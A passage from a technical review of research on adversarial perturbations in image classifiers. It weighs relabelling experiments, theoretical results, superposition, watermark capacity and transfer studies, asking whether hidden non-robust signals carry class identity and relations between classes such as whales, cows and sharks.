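Crawford and colleagues found that, on standard models, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated hidden signals. This complicates teaching class relations through hidden signals, because the perturbations that are hardest to see are also the most likely to contain nothing another model could learn. It does not rule it out, since the small perturbations allowed in the original experiment were evidently enough to convey class identity.

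Nakkiran points out that shifting every class name back by one place leaves the mathematics of the experiment unchanged. If a model trained on perturbed birds labelled "cat" learns to recognise cats, then a model trained on the same images with their correct label, "bird", should learn to call cats birds. Someone who can slightly alter every training image could therefore make a model misname ordinary images without changing any labels. Nakkiran calculates from the original figures that this would work 43.7% of the time, and he expects the method to extend to any other exchange of names. The model would learn an association that someone chose and hid in the images, but exchanging the names of two classes does not show how close they are to each other.

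### Information in the labels and in the first model

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) interprets the experiment as a special case of learning from errors. He trained a model on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it still worked on the original test set.

A new model can learn about classes from another model's mistakes if those mistakes follow a pattern. If a model mistakes a particular cat for a dog, the image probably has something in common with pictures of dogs, and labelling it "dog" passes that information to the new model. The mistakes can also convey relations between classes, because they show which classes the first model treats as similar. A new model trained on them may learn those relations without any hidden signal.

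The relabelling experiments assign labels at random or by a fixed rule, independently of the first model. Anything the new model learns from the first model must therefore come through the perturbations.

Even so, a version of Wallace's objection survives, because the first model also shaped those perturbations. The new model might be learning how the first model represents the classes instead of something present in the photographs. For class identity, there are good reasons to doubt that this fully explains the results. Networks of quite different designs learned from the same relabelled images, but nothing was learned from Nakkiran's perturbations, which were specific to one network. The signals that networks did learn from are shared by independently trained networks, which mainly have their data in common. These experiments provide no comparable evidence for class relations. If the new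 model treated whales and sharks as similar, it might have inherited that from the first model, which was trained on images showing what they look like.

### Fragments of visible patterns

A hidden signal might be a small piece of something people can see, such as the texture of a cat's whiskers, or it might have nothing to do with the animal, such as a faint trace left by the cameras that photographed most of the cats. Classes that look alike would tend to have similar fragments of visible parts, so a model using those fragments would place the whale near the shark. Unrelated traces could link any two classes, including pairs connected only by an accident of data collection.

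In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether standard networks learn such fragments. They trained models on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested those models on images that should contain only robust features.

Each test image of this kind began as a random photograph. The experimenters altered it until a robust model's internal representation of it matched that of a second photograph, then gave it the second photograph's label. Only the features that the robust model uses should then agree with the label. A model that has learned only hidden signals should do no better than chance on these images, unless those signals respond to parts of the same visible patterns.

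Springer and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a reduced-size version of the nine ImageNet groups, which they call ImageNet-9. They made four robust-only test sets for each, using robust models trained with budgets from 1/16 to 1:

| Collection | Relabelling | Ordinary test images | Robust-only images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| | Fixed | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |
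| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| | Fixed | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |

The rows for fixed relabelling are again more informative, because leaked visible features would push accuracy below chance. On ImageNet-9, the models scored about twice the chance rate. Springer and colleagues conclude that many hidden signals are "entangled" with visible patterns, and they regard accuracy under fixed relabelling as a lower bound on the effect.

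On CIFAR-10 the same models beat chance by only one to four percentage points. This lower bound is too small to be much evidence of a strong connection, though it doesn't rule one out. The CIFAR-10 model also had less to transfer to the new test, because it got only 21.9% of ordinary images right, half of what Ilyas and colleagues had achieved with fixed relabelling.

A more serious doubt is whether the test images used by Springer and colleagues contained only robust features. Crawford and colleagues applied their measure to training sets built by the same matching procedure and found that the supposedly robust-only images still contain non-robust features. That would also explain why standard training on such images yields so little robustness. In their replication, an adversarially trained model had 61.6% accuracy under attack, while a model given standard training on the "robust" images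 had 2.0%. If the test images had the same flaw, Springer and colleagues' models could have beaten chance by recognising the leftover non-robust features, without using any fragments of visible patterns.

Springer and colleagues offer a second line of evidence that avoids this problem. If hidden signals belong to visible patterns, perturbations aimed at the visible patterns should disturb the hidden signals too. The team found that attacks computed on robust models misled other networks more effectively than attacks computed on standard models. This suggests that many hidden signals are related to what people see, though how many is unclear. Any class relations those signals carry should follow appearance.

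### Medical images and ordinary damage

Most of this work uses the same few collections of everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, extended it to five medical collections, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound images and tissue slides. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and assigned the new labels at random.

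The models trained on hidden signals did far better than chance on all five datasets. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue images), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%. These figures average the accuracy over classes, so a common diagnosis doesn't inflate them. Mouton and colleagues did not try fixed labels, so some of the accuracy may come from leaked visible features, as Goh found on CIFAR-10. The figures are therefore best read as upper estimates of what the hidden signals contribute.

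They also compared standard models with robust ones, first on clean images and then on images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise, altered contrast or heavy compression:

| Collection | Training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| | Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| | Robust | 72.60% | 60.90% |

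Hidden signals seem to help models on clean images but hurt them on damaged ones. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on hidden signals alone. Their accuracy on damaged images fell to only slightly above chance in every collection except PneumoniaMNIST, where it remained high.

In four of the five medical collections, ordinary damage also ruined the hidden signals, which counts against the suggestion by Abreu and colleagues that their staged model relied on those signals when images were badly damaged. The faint pixels of the toy case withstood random noise, but blur and compression systematically remove fine detail, and a faint pattern may consist of little else. The medical results come from different images and networks, so they don't refute the suggestion, but they make it less likely. They also make explanations based on the staged model's other distinguishing features, such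 as its labels, more plausible.

### Training methods that cannot use the signals

Every result so far comes from supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that this test is too narrow. A meaningless mark in the corner of every cat picture would also help a supervised model find cats. In their view, a truly useful feature must also help models that learn in other ways.

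Li and colleagues tried three training methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different ones to different images. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After each type of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations to see how well those representations separate the classes.

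They did not relabel perturbed images in the way described above. Instead, they used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, the same matching of internal representations that Springer and colleagues used for their test images. Matching to a robust model gave them images with robust features, and matching to a standard model gave them images with hidden signals. They then divided the accuracy after training on these images by the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary images, and called the ratio relative usefulness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it came to:

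| Training method | Robust features | Hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Their summary for the same images gives 0.134 as the lowest value for hidden signals under any method, which conflicts with the 0.074. One figure is presumably an error, but both are very low. On CIFAR-10 the gap for contrastive learning was smaller, at 0.433 against 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that hidden signals are shortcuts tied to one way of training and don't capture what an image is about.

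However, the comparison favours the robust features. Li and colleagues let the images with robust features change without limit, but kept the images with hidden signals within a distance of 0.5 from an unrelated photograph. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same limit allows less change per value, which may partly explain why the hidden signals did worse there.

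Training without labels also does little to make a network learn a faint signal. Nearly everything visible in these images comes from the unrelated starting photograph, which is enough for a network to tell two images apart or fill in a missing patch. Only a label would train it to use the perturbation. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours its copies of each image, which may erase faint patterns. The failure could mean that the signals contain little of value, but it could equally mean that these methods don't teach a network to use them.

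Some of the paper's own results favour the second reading. With hidden signals taken from a contrastive model instead of a supervised one, contrastive training on CIFAR-10 reached 60.0% accuracy, while supervised training reached only 18.7%. So contrastive models do use hidden signals, but different ones from those supervised models use. The boundary between the methods isn't sharp either. Attacks built from the contrastive objective at first lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but accuracy fell to 33.2% once Li and colleagues reduced the objective to its simplest part.

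These results bear less on class relations than the paper's title suggests. Abreu and colleagues used supervised training, where models clearly can learn from hidden signals. But if the signals differ between training methods, any relations they carry might differ too. A link between whales and cows in a supervised classifier's hidden signals could then be missing from a contrastive model trained on the same photographs, and would reflect how the classifier learned more than anything about whales.

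### What the wrong answers would reveal

All of these experiments measure accuracy, but class relations show up in which wrong classes a model picks. Two models can each recognise 60% of cats, while one mistakes the rest for dogs and the other spreads them across frogs, ships and trucks. High accuracy therefore shows that the signals carry class identity, but not whether they carry class relations. In the toy case with whales, cows and sharks, a relabelling experiment would succeed with or without the fourth block of pixels.

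The shifted-label test from Ilyas and colleagues gives limited information about the model's errors. Under fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10, the new model gave the true class for 43.7% of the images and the next class on the list for 16.2%. That leaves 40.1% for the other eight classes, or about 5% each on average. The higher rate for the next class is unsurprising, because every bird in the training set was labelled "cat", so a model that uses visible content at all will sometimes label a bird "cat". The distribution of the 40.1% among the remaining classes would be more informative.

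Random relabelling is the weaker test of class identity but the better test of whether hidden signals carry class relations. Its labels favour no pair of classes, so they can't make particular mistakes more likely. Leaked visible features could, but they would push the model towards confusing classes that look alike. If a model trained this way mistook whales for cows more often than for sharks, leakage would be an unlikely explanation.

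The datasets would also have to change. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet merges closely related classes into single groups, which removes most of the relations of interest. CIFAR-100 would be better. A study would then need to report how often the new model confuses each pair of classes, and the same figures for the standard model that supplied the perturbations. Without the standard model's figures, a preference for cows over sharks could not be attributed to the hidden signals themselves, because the standard model might have had the same preference for some other reason and passed it on through every perturbation.

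## Theory: why small signals can be learned and how much they can hold

In the relabelling experiments, a new network learned to recognise cats from pictures of other things, each with a faint perturbation towards "cat". Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this must happen in certain simple networks. Their proof is also relevant to class relations because it gives a formula for what a perturbation is made of.

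### A perturbation as a blend of training images

The network in the proof has one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Kumano and colleagues assume that it trains indefinitely and that the training images are almost at right angles to one another. The inner product of two images, written ⟨x, z⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching pixel values. It is zero when the images are at right angles and large when they are bright and dark in the same places.

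Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues implies that the network makes the same decisions as a simple score:

s(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here z is a new image, xₙ and yₙ are the training images and their labels, and each λₙ is a positive weight. If s(z) is positive, the network classifies z as +1. In effect, it compares z with every training image, adding to s(z) for a resemblance to an image labeled +1 and subtracting for a resemblance to one labeled −1.

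The most efficient way to raise this score is to add a little of every +1 image and subtract a little of every −1 image. With a budget of ε and a target class t, the perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · t · Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

This looks like noise to a person because it blends thousands of images, each at a tiny strength. Every training image still leaves a trace in it, because orthogonal images don't cancel each other.

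A second network then trains on the perturbed images x + δ with the labels t. Its decisions follow the same kind of score, which multiplies each image by its label to give t·x + t·δ. Each perturbation δ contains a factor of t, and t² = 1, so all the perturbations push the score in the same direction whatever their targets were. The original images x enter with random signs and mostly cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the perturbations outweigh the original images by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of training images. The second network therefore classifies images as the first does, except those that closely resemble a few training images and hardly resemble the rest.

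Averaging 1,000 faint pixels worked for the same reason in the earlier toy case, except that the signal there added up across pixels rather than across images.

Kumano and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, using random numbers as "images" and assigning their labels at random. They added perturbations from the first network to fresh random numbers and trained a second network on the result. The second network classified the original data, which it had never seen, with an accuracy of 63% when each image had 100 values, 80% with 1,000 values and 99% with 10,000. Without the perturbations, accuracy stayed near 50%.

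In this test, the members of each class shared only a randomly assigned label, but the perturbations still conveyed the division between the classes. In such networks, a hidden signal can carry any association the first network has learned, including an accidental one.

The theory fits real photographs less well. Its strongest guarantee is for perturbations placed on random noise, where the second network should agree with the first on almost any input. But on CIFAR-10, a deeper network trained on such images reached only 10.2% accuracy, about chance. When the perturbations were placed on photographs, it reached 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones, the latter close to the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues had found. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network trained on noise to classify photographs.

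Two of the proof's assumptions are also restrictive. The perturbations must shrink as the number of training images grows and be far smaller than the ones researchers normally use, and the targets must be random. The more convincing version of the experiment uses targets that are always the opposite of the true class, and for that version Kumano and colleagues need a further assumption about which features standard networks prefer.

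### Wide networks and the role of appearance

Later the same year, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the assumption about right angles and allowed perturbations of realistic size. In exchange, they assume a very wide hidden layer. Training hardly changes any single unit in such a layer, so the units that respond to a given image stay nearly the same throughout, and the network remains simple enough to analyse. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of an image x points in the direction of

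Σ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder

The remainder matters less with more pixels per image and longer training. The new element, the weight Φ, is larger for training images that resemble x. In the simplest version of the network, Φ is 1/2 for two identical images and 1/4 for two orthogonal ones. Training images that resemble a whale picture therefore contribute more to its perturbation.

Each network's decision is governed by a sum over the training images. The second network gives the same answer as the first on a test image if three conditions hold: the first network's sum is far enough from zero to make its decision clear, the second network's sum is too, and the two sums have the same sign. The third condition nearly assumes the result, since it requires the networks' approximations to agree in order to conclude that the networks do. But Kumano and colleagues show that it holds if the test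 image resembles the training images of one class fairly consistently, and that it can fail if the image resembles half of them and is the reverse of the other half.

Both papers consider only two classes, which have a single relation, so neither covers class relations. But the simple score extends naturally to many classes by giving each class its own score. A perturbation towards "whale" would then add whale pictures and subtract the rest, and two classes would have similar perturbations whenever their average pictures were similar. Whale and shark signals would overlap because both animals appear as grey shapes in blue water, but neither would overlap with the cow signal, because cows stand in fields.

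On this account, the hidden signals in ordinary photographs carry relations of appearance, at the crude level of pixel values. This is weak evidence against the suggestion by Abreu and colleagues that non-robust features already follow meaning, because deep networks respond to much more than pixel values, which Kumano and colleagues list as a limit of their analysis.

Labels can create a shared signal between classes that don't look alike. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a small network trained on data whose clusters have centres at right angles, so that no two clusters look alike. Each of the two labels covers several clusters. They proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, leads each hidden unit to represent roughly the average of all the clusters under its label, rather than a single cluster. If whales and cows were two such clusters under the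 label "mammal", the network would treat them as similar even though their pictures had nothing in common.

The averaged signal is also fragile. With k clusters, a perturbation about √k times smaller than the best possible network could withstand is enough to reverse it, so with ten clusters the network loses about two thirds of the achievable robustness. When Li, Pan and colleagues labelled each cluster separately, the network learned the clusters individually and became robust. In this model, coarse labels produce both a relation between unlike classes and a non-robust feature. But the relation comes from the labels, so a model trained on separate labels for whales and cows would not acquire it.

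### Regions that fill almost the whole space of images

If a perturbation can carry an arbitrary division of random numbers, the content of hidden signals in real networks might be arbitrary too. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide evidence on this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a single class.

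A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class, Salvatore and colleagues looked at the region of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the region, they started from random noise, adjusted it in small steps to raise the network's confidence, and stopped at 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

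(Σ vⱼ)² / Σ vⱼ²

Here vⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th main direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over every dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues made the same measurement for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP scores an image by the cosine between its internal representations of the image and the text. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption, but they required 0.6. As a control, they used a caption of random letters.

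| Network and target | Dimensions available | Region the network assigns to the target | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, a class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ImageNet classifier, a class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a real caption | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 regions and about 20 for the photographs. The gap is very large by either measure. The random letters produced a region as large as the real captions did.

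Salvatore and colleagues conclude that any image lies close to every class, which is why small perturbations succeed. In a simplified model of class regions, the expected squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Among 18 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though those of the most robust network still had about 250 dimensions. Samples from a few of its smallest regions, such as the 80-dimensional region for "deer", looked like the animal, whereas samples from standard networks looked like noise.

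The dimension is less informative than it seems because of how the samples were made. Each sample starts as random noise, which already varies in every dimension, and in a standard network a slight adjustment is enough to move it into any class. The samples therefore remain mostly noise, and their dimension largely reflects that noise. The measurement is good evidence that a small change can move any image into any class, but the dimension would be similar for any target that small changes can reach, as it was for the random letters.

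In the control with random letters, CLIP matches faint patterns to meaningless text as readily as to meaningful text. A successful perturbation is therefore no evidence that its content relates to the meaning of its target. For example, a faint pattern that makes a model label an image a whale may have nothing to do with whales.

This doesn't show that all hidden signals are arbitrary. No photograph shows the random letters, so CLIP can't have learned a signal for them from photographs. The perturbations that make CLIP match an image to those letters may exploit quirks of one network, as Nakkiran's did. In the relabelling experiments, by contrast, networks of other designs could learn the signals and then recognise real cats. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't be the whole reason networks are easy to mislead, since robust training shrinks a class's entire region.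 They may be right, but their objection concerns why perturbations work, not what they contain.

Dimension also doesn't measure class relations. In the toy case of whales, cows and sharks, adding a fourth block of pixels that whales and cows share would hardly change the size of any region. A more direct test would be to push images towards "whale" and record how much the scores for "cow" and "shark" rise.

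### An invented set of class patterns

Whether hidden signals could carry chosen relations is partly a question of geometry, and an invented example can answer that part. Suppose someone gives each class a faint pattern of length 1 and wants the cosine between two patterns to equal the similarity between their classes:

| | Whale | Cow | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cow | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
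| Shark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Patterns like these exist. Take three noise-like images of length 1 at right angles to each other, and mix them in these proportions:

- whale = (1, 0, 0)
- cow = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- shark = (0.1, 0.033, 0.994)

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0.8 for whale and cow and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs. All three mixtures would still look like noise to a person.

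Patterns cannot reproduce every table of similarities. Suppose a table gives whale a cosine of 0.9 with both cow and shark, but gives cow and shark a cosine of 0 with each other. The whale pattern would lie about 26° from each of the other two, so the cow and shark patterns could be at most about 52° apart. Their cosine would then be at least 0.62, so it could not be 0.

In general, the table S must be positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ aᵢaⱼSᵢⱼ is never negative for any numbers aᵢ. This condition is necessary because the sum is the squared length of the mixture Σ aᵢuᵢ of the patterns uᵢ, which can't be negative. It is also sufficient because any such table can be factored as S = UUᵀ, with the patterns as the rows of U. The table above meets the condition because its eigenvalues, 0.20, 0.98 and 1.82, are all nonnegative.

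A table of WordNet path similarities also passes, as long as the concepts form a true tree. The root can have any pattern of length 1. Each child's pattern is q times its parent's, with q between 0 and 1, plus a new pattern at right angles to all the earlier ones, scaled to keep the total length at 1. The patterns of two concepts p links apart then have a cosine of q^p. Path similarity, 1/(p + 1), is the average of q^p over q from 0 to 1, and an average of tables that pass also passes. A hundred classes need at most a hundred independent patterns, and a CIFAR-100 image has room for 3,072. So geometry does not prevent a hidden signal from having overlaps that reproduce WordNet's path similarities.

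The difficulty lies in telling related classes apart. If every pattern has strength ε, two patterns with similarity s are a distance of ε√(2 − 2s) apart:

| Pair | Similarity | Distance | Confused when noise is ε/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and cow | 0.8 | 0.63ε | 17% |
| Whale and shark | 0.1 | 1.34ε | 2.2% |
| Two unrelated patterns | 0 | 1.41ε | 1.7% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that natural variation between photographs adds random noise of standard deviation ε/3 to the patterns in every direction, and that a model picks the nearer of the two patterns. Under these assumptions, the model is about ten times as likely to confuse whales and cows when the patterns encode the relation as when they are unrelated. These mistakes are mild, so the average mistake would be less severe, but accuracy would fall. Moving the whale and cow patterns as far apart as the whale and shark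 patterns are now would require making all the patterns 2.1 times as strong, which would make them easier to see. The four-block toy case avoided this problem only because its extra block strengthened the signal.

Some methods of making networks robust work against representing class relations. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained each layer of a network to keep images of the same class close together relative to images of different classes. The network withstood attacks better than one with ordinary training, and its class centres were approximately at right angles. But if the cosine between every pair of classes is near 0, a whale can't be much nearer to a cow than to a shark. Ren and colleagues note that their method doesn't take hierarchies into account.

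### Overlap from a shortage of dimensions

Someone chose the overlaps in the invented example, but some recent work traces adversarial examples to overlaps that networks can't avoid. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for those features can't all be at right angles, so an active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others, in proportion to the cosines between their directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. On ordinary images, few features are active and the disturbances stay small, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that the disturbances add up.

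Adversarial training seems to reduce this interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference, on average, in non-robust models as in robust ones. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), the features that adversarial training discarded had more interference than those it kept.

Interference between two classes could matter for class relations because it depends on the same cosine that represented similarity in the invented example. If networks placed related classes in overlapping directions, a perturbation towards "whale" would also raise the score for "cow". However, a shortage of dimensions forces very little overlap. A thousand directions in 512 dimensions can be arranged so that the typical cosine is only about 0.03. The ResNet-50s in the 2022 experiment read 100 classes from 2,048 numbers, so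 their class directions didn't have to overlap at all. A cosine of 0.8 would have to come from the images, the labels or the training method. Superposition helps explain why small perturbations can work, but it gives no reason for the overlaps to follow meaning.

### Bits in a watermark and bits in a table of relations

An invisible watermark is a message that software hides in an image and later recovers, so watermarks give a practical estimate of how much a faint signal can hold. *SpecGuard* (2025) tested messages of 64, 128 and 256 bits. At 128 bits, it recovered 99% of the bits, and its reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The perturbations in the original relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 were about as faint. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) studied messages of up to 4,096 bits, with four bits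 in each block of 8 by 8 pixels.

These numbers are not fixed limits. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, warns that longer messages can make the watermark more visible, harder to read correctly, or easier to damage. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) treats a watermark as a message sent over a noisy channel. If each element of the signal takes one of two values, it can carry at most one bit, and noise reduces this. When the noise is as strong as the signal, about 16% of the elements are misread, and by the standard formula each element can carry only 0.37 bits.

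How many bits a set of class relations needs depends on how much detail it records. For 100 classes, simple counting gives:

| What to record | All 100 classes | One class |
|---|---|---|
| The division into 20 groups of five | 326 bits | 4.3 bits (its group) |
| The five nearest classes to each class | 2,609 bits | 26 bits |
| Whether each pair is related, yes or no | 4,950 bits | 99 bits |
| The similarity of each pair, on a scale of 256 steps | 39,600 bits | 792 bits |

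Even the simplest complete table is longer than the longest message tested with SpecGuard, but each image only needs to carry the entries for its own class, such as whale. At four bits per block, a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-100 image holds 64 bits, which is enough to name the five nearest classes but not to give a yes or no for each of the other 99. Different whale pictures could carry different parts of those 99 answers, however, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to prevent a hidden signal from carrying class relations.

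The fact that an image can hold small signals is little evidence that a classifier would learn them. A watermark comes with a decoder that has been given the code or trained to read it, whereas a classifier is trained only to predict the right label. If whale pictures carry the message "related to cows" in binary, the classifier can use those bits to identify whales, as it would use a serial number. Learning to do this would not by itself make its representations of whales and cows more similar. The classifier may also ignore the message, because the visible whale is enough to predict the label.

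The overlapping patterns of the invented example are more promising, because the relation is part of the signal's shape and needs no decoding. If a model scores each class by the picture's inner product with that class's pattern, a whale pattern that adds 1 to the "whale" score also adds 0.8 to the "cow" score. But a model can also learn to cancel the overlap by scoring whales with 2.78 times the whale pattern minus 2.22 times the cow pattern. Whale pictures then still score 1 and cow pictures score 0, so the model can identify whales from the hidden signal, but its scores no longer reflect the relation.

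The kind of scoring a model learns should depend on how clearly the patterns stand out. If photographs vary so much that the model can't avoid confusing some whales with cows, scores that keep the overlap have the lowest expected loss. If the patterns are clear enough to identify every training image, the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between "whale" and "cow", which tends to erase the relation.

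## Observation of trained models: whether their errors follow meaning or appearance

Hidden signals that link whales to cows are geometrically possible, but this doesn't show that ordinary photographs contain them. Abreu and colleagues suggested that they might, as one explanation for their standard model's milder mistakes on clean images. If so, networks should pick up these relations without being trained to, and the natural place to look for them is in the networks' wrong answers, especially after a perturbation.

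### Where perturbed photographs end up

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They computed perturbations on one network, tested them on the others, and found 289,244 cases in which a perturbation misled a second network. They then checked whether the wrong answer belonged to the same WordNet group as the true class, and whether it was one of the four classes that the second network had ranked just below the correct one before the perturbation.

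The table pairs groups of similar size. The column for random errors assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other 999 classes.

| WordNet group | Classes | Errors inside the group | If errors were random | Errors among the runners-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
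| Commodities | 63 | 33.6% | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 62.2% |

Errors stay inside most groups far more often than chance would predict, even for aircraft, where the low percentage mostly reflects the group's size. The exception is mechanisms, where errors stay inside the group barely more often than chance. Felines look alike, but things with working parts don't have to, so the contrast between felines and mechanisms suggests that errors follow appearance. The comparison isn't a clean test, because a broad category such as "device" also covers things that WordNet places far apart.

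The last column shows that 71.1% of the errors across all groups were among the photograph's four runners-up. The figure for mechanisms was almost as high, although hardly any of their errors stayed in the group. The wrong answer was usually one that the unaltered photograph had already made likely, whether or not it was close in meaning.

A perturbation can make a network predict a similar class without containing any information about that class. Suppose a network scores a photograph of a greyhound 10 for "greyhound", 9 for "whippet" and 2 for "teapot". A perturbation that only lowers the greyhound score by 2 makes the network predict "whippet". The whippet score was already high because greyhounds look like whippets.

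Ozbulak and colleagues' definition of a successful transfer supports this reading. Each attack targeted a selected class, but they counted it as a success if the second network predicted any wrong class. They note that perturbations very rarely make a second ImageNet network predict the selected class. Most of the wrong predictions were therefore classes other than the selected one.

Few of these perturbations are likely to be the adversarial bugs Crawford and colleagues described, since every one misled a second network. A bigger concern is that one of the two attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. The other attack had no fixed limit but kept the total change small, and its results were nearly the same (83.2% for canines and 1.6% for mechanisms).

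### Attacks with a target chosen in advance

Letting the attacker pick the target class can test class relations more directly, because it should be easier to push a network's answer from one class to another if the network places the two close together. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tried this with five attacks on each of three ImageNet networks. For every true class, they targeted the most similar and the least similar class. One similarity measure came from WordNet, and the others came from how three trained models represent the class names.

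Attacks targeting the most similar class by WordNet succeeded 55.6% of the time on average. Attacks targeting the least similar classes succeeded between 39% and 44% of the time, depending on the measure. Similarity in meaning therefore helps an attack, but the difference is modest.

The targets chosen by CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, were about as easy to reach as WordNet's, at 55.3%. Those chosen by BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text alone, were harder to reach, at 47.7% and 45.9%. WordNet matched CLIP without containing any images, so CLIP's lead over the text-only models doesn't show that looks matter more than meaning. WordNet probably did well because its nearest neighbour to a breed of dog is usually another breed of dog.

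Random targets solve part of this problem, because they have no systematic connection with what the photograph shows. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used them to study whether two networks make the same mistake on the same perturbed image. In one experiment they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to mislead a ResNet-18 and then showed them to a VGG-16, a network of a different design. They repeated the attack against the ResNet-18 and a third network, DenseNet-121, together:

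| Outcome | Attack on ResNet-18 | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not misled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 misled, VGG-16 not | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both misled, same wrong answer | 426 | 842 |
| Both misled, different wrong answers | 250 | 216 |

When the ordinary attack misled both networks, they gave the same wrong answer in 63% of cases. If the VGG-16 had picked at random among the nine wrong classes, they would have agreed in 11%. The targets were random, so the photographs can explain little of this agreement. The perturbations must have contained something that both networks associate with a particular class. The joint attack raised the agreement to 80%, presumably because it had to rely on signals that more than one network uses. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted such agreement.

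The agreement is far from complete, even between near-identical networks. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, two networks with the same design and the same starting weights gave different wrong answers to around 20% of the images under one attack. Larger perturbations led to more shared mistakes but did not reduce how often the two networks gave different wrong answers.

Waseda and colleagues suspected that an image can contain hidden signals for two classes at once and that networks weigh them differently. They built perturbations that pushed one network towards one random class and a second network towards another. Then they repeated the relabelling experiment twice on the same images, once with each set of targets as labels. With two ResNet-18s as the attacked networks, new models reached 50% to 54% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with one set of labels and about 59% with the other.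 (As with all random relabelling, leaked visible features may account for some of this.)

When the attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, one combination failed. A new ResNet-18 trained on the labels meant for the VGG-16 scored 10.2%, which is chance, while a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% on the same data. Whether a network can learn some hidden signals therefore depends on its design.

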